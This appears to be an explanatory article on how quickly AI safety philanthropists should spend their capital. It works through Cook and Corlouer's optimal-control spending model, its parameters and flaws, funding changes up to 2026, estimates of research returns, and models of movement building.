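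Dickens's two models recommend starting at 5% and 20% a year, but they assume different median times to AGI. If the log-normal distribution keeps its shape, the first gift under the 2026 rule is roughly inversely proportional to the median, so raising the median from 7 years to 10 lowers the gift from 20% to about 14%. Most of the gap therefore comes from other differences between the models. The table extends this scaling to longer medians and adds the constant-hazard formula from the simplest case, with a 5% return and η = 0.3.

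| Median wait for AGI | Dickens's 2021 model | Dickens's 2026 rule, first year | Constant-hazard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade | 14% | 8% |
| 29 years (2050 as seen from 2021) | 3% a year at the peak | 5% | 1.3% |
| 100 years | nothing for 50 years | 1.4% | no best rate, because waiting always looks better |

With a ten-year median, the 2021 model gives the lowest spending rate, partly because its funder wants to have money after AGI. With a 100-year median, the 2021 model and the formula recommend waiting, since money can grow for decades before it is likely to matter. The 2026 rule can never recommend waiting, because money in the fund earns nothing and the pot for each arrival year starts paying out at once, however distant the year.

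If AGI is expected very soon, the value of money after AGI matters more than the investment return. A funder who follows Lifland and colleagues in expecting AGI in 2027 might give it a 50% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. Under the 2026 rule, this funder's first gift is 69% of the fund. Under the constant-hazard formula, which also treats leftover money as worthless, the funder spends about 60% in the first twelve months.

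## How does the most detailed model work, and what does it recommend?

The model that Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022 gives a funder two things to buy, research and influence, where the small models have only one. The two differ in price, how long they last and how much competition the funder faces. Research covers whatever would help AGI go well if the funder had complete control over it, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over AI development, through personal contacts or laws, for example. A funder usually needs both, since a safety technique does little good if the developer who reaches AGI first doesn't use it.

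They tentatively concluded that AI safety funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that these funders were then spending 3% at most.

### Money, research and influence

The funder starts with $4 billion, their rough estimate of what the effective altruism community had available for AI safety. Capital changes according to

M′ = r(t) × M − x − y,

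where x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. Apart from the second kind of spending and a return that changes over time, this is the same equation as in the simplest case. The stocks of research, R, and influence, I, follow

R′ = x^η × R^α − λ × R

I′ = y^η × I^α × c(t) − λ × I.

Research and influence each have their own η, α and λ, for which Cook and Corlouer give these best guesses:

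| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent, η | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 | 0.3 |
| Yearly loss, λ | 3% | 25% |

Returns diminish faster for influence than for research, and doubling a year's spending on influence buys only 15% more of it. Influence also wears off much faster, because the developers whom the funder knows may fall behind others. Half of it is gone after 2.8 years, compared with 23 years for research.

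The exponent α describes how the existing stock affects the price of adding to it. At α = 0.3, a funder with twice as much influence gains 23% more from the same spending, because people who already trust an organisation are easier to persuade. Research could become cheaper as the field grows, if it attracts more talented people or splits its problems into parts that many can work on at once. It could also become more expensive, if newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. Cook and Corlouer didn't know which effect was stronger, so they set α to zero.

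The factor c(t) represents competition for influence. It falls as more groups try to influence AI developers and as more companies try to build AGI. In the model, c(t) is 1 in 2015, 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, then follows an S-shaped curve down to 0.02. If c(t) halves, a funder has to spend 32 times as much in a year (2^(1/0.2)) to gain the same influence. Influence is therefore cheapest early on, but if AGI arrives late, most of the influence bought early will have worn off by then.

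### From preparedness to the chance of success

The two stocks combine into preparedness:

preparedness = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function and often use it to describe how labour and machines combine to produce goods. The parameter γ sets the relative importance of research, and Cook and Corlouer use 0.6. ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. They are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1, while at very low values the scarcer one limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer chose ρ = 0.3 because they saw AGI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody could solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

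A world with 100 units of research and 100 units of influence has a preparedness of 100, whatever the value of ρ. A world with 200 units of research and no influence has a preparedness of 120 at ρ = 1, but only 36 at ρ = 0.3.

The S-shaped curve for the chance of success is a logistic function:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − m))),

where m is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success and l sets how steep the curve is. The user enters l and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and the tool works out m. For the main results, there are three levels of difficulty, with l at 0.20 for easy, 0.10 for medium and 0.05 for hard. The first row below holds their assumed chances of success today, and the other rows follow from the formula.

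| Preparedness gained since today | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 units | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 20 units | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| 40 units | over 99% | 86% | 24% |
| 80 units | over 99% | over 99% | 69% |

Gaining 20 units takes years. Cook says the results measure money in millions of dollars, so spending $240 million a year on research adds 5.2 units of research a year (240^0.3), before any loss of older work. Doubling the spending to $480 million raises the gain to 6.4 units a year. Preparedness rises more slowly than research unless influence grows as well.

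The funder's aim is the same weighted sum as before, with an integral in place of the yearly sum.

### How the software finds a schedule

The best schedule for this system has no simple formula, so Cook and Corlouer find it numerically. They use optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time, such as a rocket in flight.

The method gives each stock a costate variable, which economists would call a shadow price. The shadow price of money in 2028 is how much an extra dollar in 2028 would add to expected success if the funder used it as well as possible. Research and influence have shadow prices too, per unit of each. The Hamiltonian combines all of this for a single moment:

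H = Q × p × e^(−dt) + v_M × M′ + v_R × R′ + v_I × I′,

where v_M, v_R and v_I are the shadow prices of money, research and influence. The first term is the success that the present stocks would bring if AGI arrived now. The other terms are the changes in the three stocks, valued at their shadow prices. Buying research lowers M′ and raises R′, so the Hamiltonian rises only if the research is worth more than the money. The funder should keep buying until

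v_M = v_R × η × x^(η−1) × R^α.

At that point, the last dollar spent on research is worth as much as a dollar left in the fund. The rule for influence is the same, with c(t) included.

The shadow prices also change from year to year. The shadow price of money falls at the rate r(t), because a dollar received later has less time to grow. The shadow price of research depends on the arrival dates still to come, since research can only help with those. It corresponds to the weight W(t) in the simplest case, but also accounts for discounting and the yearly loss.

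The equations are hard to solve because some of the necessary information comes from the start of the plan and some from the end. In 2022, the funder knows how much money, research and influence it has, but not their shadow prices. At the end of the plan, in 2100, the fund is empty, and more research or influence would be worth nothing. Mathematicians call this a boundary-value problem. Cook and Corlouer solve it with a routine in SciPy, a free library of scientific software. The routine starts with a guess at how all three stocks and their shadow prices develop over the whole period, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, and adjusts it until the errors are small.

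A schedule can satisfy all these equations without being the best one, because the equations only guarantee that small changes to the schedule don't help. A very different schedule might still do better. An S-shaped success curve can easily produce more than one schedule that satisfies the equations. For example, a funder might do well by spending fast to reach the steep part of the curve before 2030, or by saving to reach it in the 2040s, while a compromise between the two does worse than either. Cook and Corlouer use further optimisation to avoid settling on an inferior schedule, but they warn that it doesn't always work.

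### Nine combinations of timeline and difficulty

For their main results, Cook and Corlouer combined the three levels of difficulty with three log-normal timeline distributions. The shortest gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030. The middle one gives 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the longest gives 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

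| Median date for AGI | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 9% | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The ranges are there because the text gives several figures for the same case. For a hard problem and a 2040 median, it gives 8% in one place and 6% in another. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, it gives 5%, 6.5% and 9%. It also describes the hard case with a 2050 median as the most cautious of the nine, which can't be true if the right figures are 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050. The right figures are more likely about 8% for 2040 and 5% to 6.5% for 2050.

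In all nine cases, about half of the money goes to research and half to influence. Influence spending falls faster after 2030, probably because competition has made influence so expensive by then.

These spending rates look less drastic given the fund's assumed return, which averages roughly 14% a year between 2022 and 2030. A funder who spends 12% a year, as in the middle case, still has nearly $5 billion in 2030. At 4% a year, the fund grows to about $9 billion. The fund shrinks quickly only under the 2030 median, where spending 35% a year leaves less than $1 billion by 2030.

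### Why a harder problem can mean more or less spending

With a 2030 median, spending rises from 25% to 35% as the problem gets harder, but with the later medians it falls. Cook and Corlouer call this interesting but don't explain it, though the success curves and the rule from the simplest case suggest a reason.

If the problem is easy, 20 units of preparedness raise the chance of success from 25% to 95%. A funder wants those units soon even if AGI is probably decades away, because the main danger is that AGI arrives before they are in place. Once they are, more money adds very little, so even a funder who expects AGI by 2030 doesn't need to spend the whole fund quickly. The best spending rate therefore depends only moderately on the timeline and stays between 15% and 25%.

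If the problem is hard, the funder stays far below the flat top of the curve in the 2020s, and each unit of preparedness adds at least as much as the one before. The decision is then closer to the simplest case, where the funder compares the hazard rate with the return. With a 2030 median, the hazard rate overtakes the return around 2027, so saving soon becomes worse than spending. With the two later medians, the hazard rate never reaches 5% and the return never falls below 8.5%, so saving is better. The advantage of saving is larger if the problem is hard, because a unit of preparedness is worth 6.5 times as much at the middle of the hard curve as it is today, and a funder with decades to spare has a chance of getting there.

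### How much the better schedule gains

Cook and Corlouer compare each schedule with a simple alternative, in which the funder spends 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year. The best schedule raises expected success by these percentages:

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

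They describe these figures as lower bounds, partly because better schedules may exist than the ones the software found. The figures are relative gains, so if spending 4% a year gave a 30% chance of success, an improvement of 39.3% would raise it to 42%. Their summary puts the gains at 15% to 50%, but only three of the nine figures are above 15%.

In the model's standard case, increasing the budget by 50% raises expected success by 22%. By that measure, the 14.9% gain in the middle of the table is worth about as much as increasing the budget by a third.

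A large change in the spending rate doesn't always bring a large gain. In the hard case with a 2030 median, the funder should spend almost nine times as much as the 4% rule allows, yet this raises expected success by only 12.3%. If AGI arrives early and the problem is hard, the world is badly unprepared under either plan. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best rate is already close to 4%, so switching to it gains little.

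In every cell of the table, the model supports higher spending than funders' 4% in 2022, but a funder who thought the problem was hard and AGI was distant would lose almost nothing by staying at 4%.

Cook and Corlouer also compare their schedules with spending only the investment income, and find gains of 5% to 15% in most cases. They report a gain of 15% for a hard problem and a median AGI arrival date of 2030. That is more than the gain over the 4% rule in the same case, so spending the income must do slightly worse than spending 4%. This is odd, because spending the income means starting at about 20% a year, much closer to the recommended 35%. An S-shaped success curve could explain this, but it may also be a mistake.

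### Plans for a funder who doubts the inputs

Each of the nine schedules is best for a funder who is certain of the values of about 40 inputs. In *Tristan Cook's Shortform* (November 2022), Cook replaced nearly all of these guesses with ranges and looked for plans that do well across them. The method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates how well a plan does, and repeats this many times. In some of the draws, the fund loses money for a while.

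The plans in this exercise are much simpler than the earlier schedules. If the funder has to spend the same share of capital every year, the best share is 4% to 6%. If the funder can change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan is to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% a year afterwards. In both plans, the funder splits the money equally between research and influence. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

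In most of the nine cases, the recommended spending for the 2020s is much higher than this. One reason is that a fixed rate has to work for the whole century. Spending 30% a year makes sense for a funder who expects AGI by 2030, but a funder who can't lower that rate will have almost nothing left if AGI takes until 2045.

Averaging over possible worlds also lowers the best spending rate. Suppose the funder from the simplest case, with a 5% return and η = 0.3, gives equal odds to a hazard rate of 20% and one of 2.9%. If the funder knew which was right, the best spending rate would be 26% for the first and 2% for the second. A funder who doesn't know, and must pick one permanent rate, should choose about 2.3%, far below the midpoint of 14%. Spending 2.3% loses about a third of the achievable progress if the hazard is high, and spending 14% loses about a third if it is low. But the funder can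 achieve six times as much progress in the low-hazard world, because there is more time, so losing a third of it is much worse.

If the same funder can change the rate over time, the best schedule starts at 4.6% and falls towards 2% as the years pass without AGI. Cook's plan of 8% followed by 6% has the same pattern. In the full model, the effect should be weaker, because the chance of success can't go above 100% however much time there is.

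Cook's simulation also lets the funder spend some of the remaining money during a warning period, which makes saving more attractive. He expected the recommended spending rates to be higher without this feature.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook used the original model to estimate how much planning for the wrong date reduces expected success. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, with the Metaculus forecast at the time, which had a median of 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, a funder who goes from almost certain of the later date to almost certain of the earlier one can raise expected success by about 40% by changing plans. The gain is about 20% for a funder who changes their mind in the other direction. If the problem is hard, the most harmful mistake is to be confident in short timelines and wrong.

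If the funder's confidence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, a new schedule gains little or nothing. So a funder who is unsure which of the two forecasts is right doesn't need to recalculate after every piece of AI news. Cook had less confidence in these results than in the earlier ones, and expected the gains to be smaller for plans that allow for uncertainty about the other inputs.

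### Could so much extra spending do any good?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had advised on the project, took the result seriously but had trouble believing it. To spend several times as much, funders would have to accept much weaker grant applications. That seemed to him such a bad idea that he thought something in the model had to be wrong, though he wasn't sure what.

The model allows for extra spending going to weaker projects. In the middle case, a funder who raises its spending rate from 3% to 12% spends $480 million a year instead of $120 million. At η = 0.3, four times the spending buys about 1.5 times as much research, so each extra dollar buys, on average, about a sixth as much research as a dollar did before. A funder with a large reserve and a deadline might reasonably accept that lower return.

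Kokotajlo suspected that the extra money would do nothing, or even cause harm. Funders might already have been paying for every project that looked worthwhile, and a community that suddenly spent several times as much could get a reputation for waste. The formula x^η can't represent either possibility, because it always gives more progress for more money. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that grantmakers in 2022 seemed to be short of time to vet applications and of good projects that could absorb large sums, and that the model doesn't allow these limits to ease as funders start new projects. If they do ease, a gradual increase in spending would be better than a sudden jump to 12%.

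### The errors and the missing revision

The economist Phil Trammell, whose work on patient philanthropy came before this model, was more critical. He thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls all AI safety money, but after a quick read he judged that the model contained mistakes serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. He recommended that anyone who wanted a better answer start from this model and check every detail.

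Trammell's main example concerns spending during a warning period. The model's value for this spending wrongly depends on whether the user counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results because they assume no such spending. That is a good defence of the nine schedules, but only against this error. The Monte Carlo results do include spending after a warning, but they use the same returns exponent before and after it, which probably avoids the problem. Cook said at the time that he hadn't yet properly gone through Trammell's other points.

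One of the smaller errors affects the 3% yearly loss for research, which comes from a guess that 1% to 30% of research on today's language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Cook and Corlouer spread that loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the guess implies a loss of 4% to 16% a year. The error may not matter much, because in the simplest case a constant loss rate doesn't affect the best schedule if the hazard rate is also constant.

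Cook hoped to write a follow-up with corrections and newer inputs, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. He later commented that he had not computed the results with a corrected approach. His work on accurate timelines extends the original model without fixing it.

The published rates therefore still date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer derived their figure of $4 billion for AI safety from $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Forecasters also now expect AGI sooner. In this model, the best spending rate is usually lower for a smaller fund and higher for an earlier AGI date, so a funder would have to run the tool again to find out which change matters more.

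## Which other inputs move the answer, and how well are they known?

Besides the arrival date, the spending rate depends on inputs that funders know only roughly. The values in Cook and Corlouer's model are Cook's guesses, and he wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He gave wide 90% confidence intervals for most of them. The last column of the table shows how near-term spending changed when Cook and Corlouer varied one input, or a related pair, and kept the rest fixed.

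| Input | Best guess | 90% interval | Effect of a higher value on the spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent η, research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Raises it |
| Returns exponent η, influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Raises it |
| Growth of capital at the start | 20% a year | 5% to 40% | Raises it |
| Growth of capital in the long run | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% | Raises it |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% | Raises it |
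| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion | Raises it |
| Yearly loss of research | 3% | 1% to 20% | Not tested alone |
| Yearly loss of influence | 25% | 15% to 300% | Not tested alone |
| Effect of existing research on the price of more, α | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | Raises it, and so does a lower value |

The yearly losses are continuous rates, so at 300% a year the funder loses half of its influence in under three months.

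### Inputs that act like a bigger budget

A richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital because the success curve is S-shaped. Suppose three funders with $400 million, $4 billion and $40 billion each spend a tenth of their starting capital every year on research alone. At η = 0.3, they gain about 3, 6 and 12 units of research a year. On the medium-difficulty curve, the chance of success starts at 10% and reaches 50% after 22 units. The richest funder reaches 50% in under two years, the middle one in just under four, and the poorest in more than seven.

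Each unit adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success at the start of that curve and 2.5 points at the 50% mark. Much of the research the poorest funder buys now will therefore help only if AGI comes late enough for further research to build on it. In that case, money left to grow until later can achieve as much or more, so the poorest funder has a reason to save. The richest funder has little reason to save, because a few years of spending already bring the chance of success close to the flat top of the curve.

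Faster capital growth also raises the recommended spending rate, whereas in the simplest case it lowers it. The shape of the success curve probably explains this too. At the assumed growth rates, $4 billion left unspent becomes about $15 billion in ten years, compared with $6.6 billion at a constant 5%. A funder who expects to have $15 billion can spend more now, because the curve flattens near the top and the last few billions would add little. If the payoff instead rises in proportion to progress, the curve doesn't flatten, and the reward for waiting matters more. Even at 5% growth, Cook and Corlouer find that funders should spend faster than their capital grows.

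The effect of the returns exponent, η, is harder to interpret. Cook and Corlouer compared their best guesses with values 50% lower and 50% higher, and found that a higher η means faster spending. But in the simplest case, a higher η lowers present spending whenever the return is above the hazard rate, as it is with their 2040 and 2050 timelines.

The two results probably differ because raising η changes both how quickly returns diminish and how much research a given budget buys. With money counted in millions of dollars, spending $240 million in a year buys 2.3 units of research at η = 0.15, 5.2 units at 0.3 and 11.8 units at 0.45. The user fixes today's chance of success and how much each further unit adds to it. On the medium curve, one year of research would then raise the chance of success from 10% to 12%, 16% or 27%, leaving influence aside. So a funder with a high η is also far more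 productive, and spends faster for the same reason that a rich one does. The size of this effect also depends on the unit in which money is counted. A fairer test would adjust the steepness of the curve so that a year of spending at today's level bought the same gain at every η.

### Discounting and decay

A higher discount rate makes late success worth less, so the funder spends sooner. This matters most to a funder who expects AGI to take a long time. In the simplest case, with a 5% return, raising the discount rate from zero to 2% raises the best spending rate from 2% to nearly 5% if the median wait is 24 years. If the median wait is 3.5 years, the best spending rate rises only from 26% to 29%.

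A commenter on Cook and Corlouer's post thought 2% a year was "way too high" for the risk of existential catastrophes other than AI. If the rate covered only those risks, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 would be 79%. It would be 32% at 0.5% a year and 98% at 5%. But the 2% also covers smaller catastrophes that would make the work useless, and risks nobody has thought of. Cook and Corlouer mention that a user could raise it further to allow for other people solving the problem first. Even so, 79% seems high, and a lower rate would weaken the case for spending quickly, mainly for funders who expect AGI to arrive late.

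Decay of research and influence can favour spending either sooner or later. In the simplest case, it either makes no difference or favours waiting. But Cook and Corlouer describe a case where decay favours spending now, even with a median AGI arrival date of 2050. In their case, research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either wears off quickly or soon becomes expensive. Influence bought in the 2020s won't last until 2050, and by then it may cost too much to buy again. Success is therefore hard to achieve if AGI arrives late, so a funder does better to concentrate on preparing for an early arrival.

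The answer also depends on how well research can substitute for influence. By Cook's estimates, funders in 2022 already had much more research than influence, after weighting each by importance. If the two are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend heavily to make up the shortage of influence. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper and lasts longer.

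### Research that gets cheaper or more expensive

Cook and Corlouer set α to zero because they couldn't tell whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. They also tried α = 0.5 (cheaper) and α = −0.5 (more expensive), and both called for faster spending. The result for α = −0.5 surprised them more, and they left it for later work.

The equation for research suggests an explanation. If research doesn't decay, R′ = x^η × R^α gives

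R^(1−α) = (1 − α) × (the sum of x^η over all years so far).

Whatever α is, effort in an early year adds as much to the final stock as the same effort in a later year. But α affects how the stock grows with total effort. At α = 0.5, doubling total effort quadruples the stock, so the funder reaches the steep part of the success curve much sooner, as if it had a bigger budget. At α = −0.5, doubling total effort raises the stock by only 59%. The funder then gains less from saving for a large push later, which may be why it should spend more now.

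### From 2022 to 2026

Two of the model's inputs, the starting budget and the growth rate, depended on the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried lost within weeks of the model's publication. Without that money, Cook's method gives a budget of about $1.9 billion for AI safety instead of $4 billion. In the standard case, halving the budget lowers expected success from 0.32 to 0.22. Cook based the 20% growth rate on the community's wealth rising from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. Without Bankman-Fried's money, it rose to $15.3 billion, or by 6% to 7% a year, which is close to the 5% that Cook and Corlouer call "highly pessimistic". Both corrections lower the recommended spending rate for late 2022.

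Spending has grown a lot since then. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The figures from 2024 onward are commitments, and some of the grants will pay for two or three years of work.

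Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for each of the main funders. These add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, but some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Cook and Corlouer's estimate for 2022 is at most $120 million.

The capital available today is much less certain than the spending. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. That money is for all causes. If 15% of it went to AI safety, the share Cook assumed in 2022, the field would have $55 billion. At 5%, it would have $18.5 billion, still above the top of Cook's interval.

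A funder can't count on all of this money. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. But Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledges aren't legally binding and that the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell. The company has also put shares worth about $74 billion into its own charitable fund, with no timetable for paying the money out. One estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell from $156 billion to $144 billion when the share price dropped over a few days.

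If AI safety capital is $55 billion, this year's spending is about 3% of it, the same as the upper estimate for 2022. This ratio is misleading because most of this year's money comes from older donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose wealth isn't part of the $370 billion. Those donors are spending faster than they did in 2022, while the new fortunes have mostly not been sold yet.

The model also assumes that capital grows smoothly, at a rate proportional to its size, whereas the new money will arrive in a few large blocks. Cook and Corlouer tried a version in which new funders arrive over time and doubted that it would change their recommendations much, but they weren't considering an inflow ten times the size of the existing fund. If a funder with $4 billion is likely to have $40 billion in two years, much of the case for spending like a rich funder already applies.

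Whether the field can use so much money is a separate problem. A hiring post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimates that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money goes unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups could do useful things with more money without meeting Coefficient's funding standard, and that staff don't have time to re-examine every grantee every few months. If the shortage is real, η is low now and will rise as funders hire, which is a reason to delay some grants but not the hiring.

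In a rough scenario model from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), donors want to give $6.8 billion a year by 2028, but the field can use only $0.9 billion of it well. That limit would be about four times the model's figure for 2025. By Manifund's broader count, giving will more than triple this year alone, so either the model's limit is too low or funders will soon reach it.

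### How to measure the returns exponent

One way to estimate η is to ask a grantmaker how good the last grant of the year would be, compared with now, if the field's budget doubled. In the model, doubling the budget multiplies the value of the last dollar by 2^(η−1), which is 0.62 at η = 0.3. A grantmaker who thinks the last grant would be half as good is assuming logarithmic returns, the limit as η approaches zero, which is below Cook's entire interval. With logarithmic returns and a constant hazard rate, the best spending rate equals the hazard rate plus any discount rate, regardless of the investment return.

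Cook and Corlouer suggest estimating η from data on research output, such as citations or votes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If η is low, a small share of the spending should produce most of the progress. But a skewed distribution of results doesn't show that returns diminish, because funders choose projects before they know the results. If funders couldn't tell good projects from bad ones at all, the last dollar of the year would be as useful on average as the first, and η would be close to 1 however skewed the results were.

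Comparing grants of different sizes avoids this problem. If output is proportional to funding raised to some power, a plot of log output against log funding is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) estimates this slope for 374 university researchers in Canada. It ranged from 0.22 to 1.14, depending on the field and the measure of output. For the number of papers, the slope was about 0.4 in both animal biology and ecology, and 0.84 in chemistry. For the number of very highly cited papers, which is perhaps closer to what a safety funder wants, it was between 0.22 and 0.43.

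These lower slopes are near Cook's guess, but they compare researchers with larger and smaller grants, while η describes what happens when a whole field gets more money in a year. A field can spend extra money on more researchers instead of larger grants. Better researchers also tend to win larger grants, which would make money look more effective than it is. When Fortin and Currie followed the same people over time, those whose funding rose didn't publish more on average.

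Studies of larger units give higher values of η. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review, found mixed results for universities and increasing returns for countries, meaning that doubling inputs more than doubles output. An η above 1 would overturn these models' advice to spread spending over several years. But comparing large and small countries doesn't show what a country would gain by suddenly doubling its research budget, which is closer to the funder's choice.

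Software research has better data, though even there Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls frequent measurements the exception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. This number is the returns to research effort divided by the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. In Cook and Corlouer's notation, the ratio is η/(1 − α), so their best guesses for safety research imply 0.3. If safety research is anything like chess programming, the chess estimate suggests that their two guesses together may be too pessimistic. It can't show which guess is wrong, because it fits η = 0.83 with α = 0 and η = 0.3 with α = 0.64 equally well.

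There seems to be no published estimate of η for AI safety funding. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of safety rules for AI companies, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that half of a company's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power given to safety. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100% then makes knowledge grow 2.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an η of about 0.34. That is close to Cook's 0.3, but both figures are assumptions.

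AI systems that do safety research could make direct measurement possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small language models. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on several benchmarks. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher $150.

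A funder could give separate groups of agents budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 for the same problem and plot the logarithm of the best score against the logarithm of the budget. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line would flatten near the top even if the research were still productive. A larger budget also buys more attempts, and the best of many attempts is partly luck, although testing the winning method on a new benchmark would remove most of that luck. The result would apply to problems that already have good benchmarks. Safety funders also pay for research into how to measure the other problems, and this experiment can't value that work.

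## What changes when spending builds a field that keeps growing?

In the models so far, money either stays in the fund and grows, or leaves it and buys progress. But a grant that trains researchers or starts a new organisation can also lead to more progress later, and the field it builds may grow faster than the stock market.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and the hazard rate for AGI's arrival is 10% a year. Spending the money on research now buys $1 million of research. Investing it at 5% for seven years and then spending it buys an expected $0.7 million of research, given the 50% chance that AGI arrives first. Now suppose the funder spends the money on training instead, and the resulting capacity grows by 20% a year. After seven years it can do $3.6 million worth of work, or an expected $1.8 million given the same chance that AGI arrives first. Training is the best of the three options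 here, but if the field grows by less than about 10% a year, paying for research now is better.

### Growing first and working later

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risk are best done early. He argued that people can't see distant threats clearly. Someone who spends ten years on a specific problem may learn that it was the wrong one, or that others would have solved it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction had ten times as much. An early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.

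A hundredfold increase takes 25 years at 20% growth a year. The expert surveys Ord cited left about that long before AGI, with median dates of 2040 and 2050. Over seven years, the same growth multiplies an hour of work by less than four. The nearsightedness problem also shrinks as AGI gets closer, so both of Ord's reasons for putting growth first are weaker for a funder who expects AGI around 2033.

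Ord expected double-digit growth to last only until the movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Some research has to start early anyway, because its steps must happen in order or because a new field needs results before academics will take it seriously. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again 12 years later, one commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand.

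A movement that only ever recruits achieves nothing, so recruiting can't always be better than direct work. Cotton-Barratt (2015) starts from this point in *How valuable is movement growth?* and asks when each is better. His model tracks people's awareness of a movement separately from their inclination towards it. This matters for a funder in a hurry, because a publicity campaign could raise awareness quickly while making people less inclined to join.

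*Movement building and investing to give later* considers a world where many people come to share a movement's outlook only through slow contact with existing members, and money can't speed this up. A funder there should save only if it can still use the money to recruit people efficiently later. If it takes five years to turn a student into a useful researcher, a funder can't make up for a late start by spending ten times as much in the last year before AGI.

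### Money, people and recruiting

Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, study a movement that has both money and people. Members can do direct work, recruit others, or earn money for the movement. Sempere's 2020 draft gives explicit equations, which with its example values are roughly

M′ = rM − a − b + w × E

L′ = β × (b^0.5 × B^0.5)^0.44 − 0.05 × L.

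M is the movement's money and L is its number of members. Each year the movement spends an amount a on direct work and b on recruiting. E is the number of members who earn money for it, w is what each of them gives per year, B is the number of recruiters, and β sets how easy recruiting is. Every year 5% of members leave. Doubling both the recruiters and their budget brings in only 36% more recruits (2^0.44 ≈ 1.36).

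The main result of the 2021 version applies to "patient" movements, whose discount rate is low enough that

d < r − γ × (1 − η),

where γ is the yearly growth in labour productivity. In the long run, a patient movement stops growing in size, and the shares of members doing direct work and recruiting settle down. Its spending on both keeps growing exponentially, but at different rates, so nearly all the money ends up in one of them. Which one depends on where money can more easily replace people. If the answer is recruiting, the movement reaches what Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state, with almost all of its budget going to finding new members. They also find that patient movements eventually do better to hire outsiders than to have members earn money for the cause.

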